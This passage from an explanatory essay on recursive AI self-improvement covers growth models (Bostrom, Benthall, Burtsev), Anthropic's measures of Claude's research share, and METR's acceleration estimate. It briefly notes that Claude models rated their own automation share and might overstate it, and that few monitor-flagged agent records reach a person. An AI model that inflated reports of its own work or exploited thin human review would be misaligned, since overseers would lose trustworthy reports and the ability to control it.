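The step from one machine to a community of machines is also doubtful. Hall's community succeeds because its members disagree, but a thousand copies of the same model start with the same assumptions and will tend to make the same mistakes. Hall himself wonders whether a single mind with unlimited time might get stuck in its ways. Developers can give copies different instructions or training, but it is unclear how much real disagreement this would produce.

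Hall expected the process to be slow, partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers." But programming was one of the first professional skills that language models acquired. His other reasons have held up better, especially his point that a community needs time to develop a theory and more time to put it into practice.

### Rising difficulty

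Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that the environment will slow the loop down. He starts with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence *I* grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Intelligence, *I*, grows at the rate *O*/*R*, where *O* is the effort that goes into improving the system and *R*, its "recalcitrance", is how hard the system is to improve. If a more intelligent system contributes proportionally more effort and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But *R* may also rise as the system uses up the easy improvements. Suppose *O* is 2*I* + 1 and *R* is *I* + 1. The growth rate is then 1 when *I* is 0, 1.9 when *I* is 9 and 1.99 when *I* is 99. The rate never reaches 2, so there is no explosion.

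To find out how *R* behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers part of improving at anything. A system that predicts from data could improve if its calculations were more accurate or faster, if it started from better assumptions, or if it had more informative data. Accuracy can't exceed perfection, and speed can't exceed what the hardware allows. The starting assumptions are by definition what the system believes before it sees any data, so it has no rational way to improve them. Only data have no upper bound, but to collect them the system has to interact with whatever it is studying, and how hard that becomes depends on the environment.

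Benthall's conclusion fits the theorems about closed systems, but the limits he identifies may be very distant. No existing machine comes close to Solomonoff's ideal learner, which calculates perfectly. A system can also take its starting assumptions for a new task from data on earlier tasks, as Baxter's learner does, so data can improve later learning as well as later predictions. The outcome also depends on how fast *R* rises. If *R* rose only with the square root of intelligence, growth would keep speeding up, though more slowly than an exponential. Benthall lists the difficulty of getting data as unknown and does not consider his argument decisive.

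Delays slow the loop even when *b* is high. Suppose *b* is 2, so each round adds twice as much as the last. If a round is a software test that takes an hour, the gains soon become enormous, but if it is a clinical trial that measures five-year survival, only three rounds fit in 15 years.

### The condition for runaway growth

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts feedback, rising difficulty and delay into one model. Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects, and he asks the same kind of question about improvements in AI. The answer is

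R = χ*a*/σ.

The recursive gain, *a*, is how strongly an increase in AI capability would raise the productivity of AI research if nothing got in the way. The "operational closure", χ, is the fraction of this benefit that reaches the next system after testing and training. The last quantity, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder.

If *a* is 2, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1.25, then R is 0.8 and the effect of any single improvement dies away. If the company gets better at testing its AI's proposals, raising χ to 0.75, R rises to 1.2 and improvements start to amplify one another, even though the AI is no more capable than before. The threshold in Burtsev's model does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

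R plays much the same role as *b*. When R is below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the effect of a small, steady push from outside by 1/(1 − R). In the basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress does not prove that R is above 1. A company whose R has just risen above 1 may see only an ordinary acceleration.

The delay limits how fast gains can compound. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, the extra capability can at most double every six months, however much the company spends.

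Runaway growth also requires R to stay above 1. If a way of building AI has a limit, progress gets harder as AI nears it, and R eventually falls below 1 again. A new kind of model or training method could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which only *a* varies. Dividing *a* by 4 gives the starting value of R in each case.

| Recursive gain *a* | R at the start | Years to human-level AI | Further years to far superhuman AI |
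|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the pace so that AI without feedback would reach human level in 2050, roughly as experts had predicted in surveys, and nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ. These years are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between them is more informative than the dates themselves. In the second row, R never reaches 1, but feedback still brings far superhuman AI forward by about 22 years. Feedback also shortens the second interval much more than the first, because its effects have had longer to build up.

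Companies can also cross the threshold together even if none would alone. If each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further units there and, through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other, then each unit leads to 1.1 further units in total, which is above the threshold of 1.

### What the AI does and what its developers do

For a company that develops AI, the relevant environment is mostly training runs and experiments. Someone has to decide what to try, choose the data, write the code, run the training, interpret the results and accept or reject the new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try.

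AI took over much of the engineering first. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while choosing which problems mattered was still a bottleneck. Programming in general shows a similar division. In the about 400,000 Claude Code sessions analysed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people typically decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

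Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the share of cases in which Claude's judgement matched the researcher's rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But choosing a single step is a much smaller decision than choosing which project to pursue for a year, and the test provides little evidence about the larger decision.

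In September, Anthropic began publishing measurements of the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes them as a way to show the public how fast AI is building its successors. The best-known result is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

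The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

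The rise since February is too large to dismiss, even though Claude models did the rating and might overestimate their own contribution. But it measures only who does the work, not how much more work gets done or how much the next model benefits, so it gives no value for Burtsev's *a*, χ or σ.

People have a larger role in judging the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that in nearly all the research it covers, an automatic signal evaluates each improvement, while people check the outcomes and decide what to release. The survey also cites a problem called "scientific amnesia", in which automated researchers' behaviour improves from one project to the next but they don't build up the kind of knowledge of method that made human science cumulative.

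Human checking can also be limited. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, of which about 50 go to a person. Still, some of the remaining human control is deliberate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because it isn't certain that models will reliably do what their developers intend. If companies follow that advice, they will sometimes hold χ below what their models would allow.

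### Whether progress has sped up

The most detailed outside study of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's published reasoning is incomplete because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

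Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain.

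Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a far larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because progress also comes from more computing power for training, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, quadrupling the labour alone only doubles the rate of discovery, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. However, people can badly misjudge such gains. In a trial that METR published in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

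If Cotra is right, most of the extra work doesn't produce progress, because experiments need computing power that AI researchers can't create by working faster. Cotra nonetheless thinks the acceleration could compound quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report the same way and stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a doubling does not show that the gains will grow without limit, because by the formula for compounding, a loop with *b* at 0.5 would also double the effect of the people's own work and then add nothing more.

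AI may not have caused the change. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to help much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration among the leading models to April 2024 and notes that it coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same effect a year and a half later. This would explain why each company sped up once, though METR may have seen evidence against it in the material that Anthropic redacted.

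Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant that AI helps a great deal, and progress could still be steady if the work is also getting harder.

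OpenAI's figures show the sharpest change. In November, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

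The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved mainly through later training. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that was already available. As Kaplan points out, the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning. Broader indexes of capability show no matching break, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Pretraining has clearly sped up at OpenAI,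 but the curve can't show whether AIs doing research caused this.

Better data may have contributed more to pretraining than better models have. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held only about nine billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to select the most useful text.

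Large models may gain less from careful selection, because they have room for more mediocre text. But automated researchers could probably speed up data selection, since they can train small models on different selections and compare the results. A better model would then choose better data for its successor, which is the simplest form of the loop. Patel and Han warn that selection can improve a fixed collection only so much, and they didn't test whether text written by AI can extend the collection. If it can't, further gains from data will depend on how fast developers can collect new material from outside.
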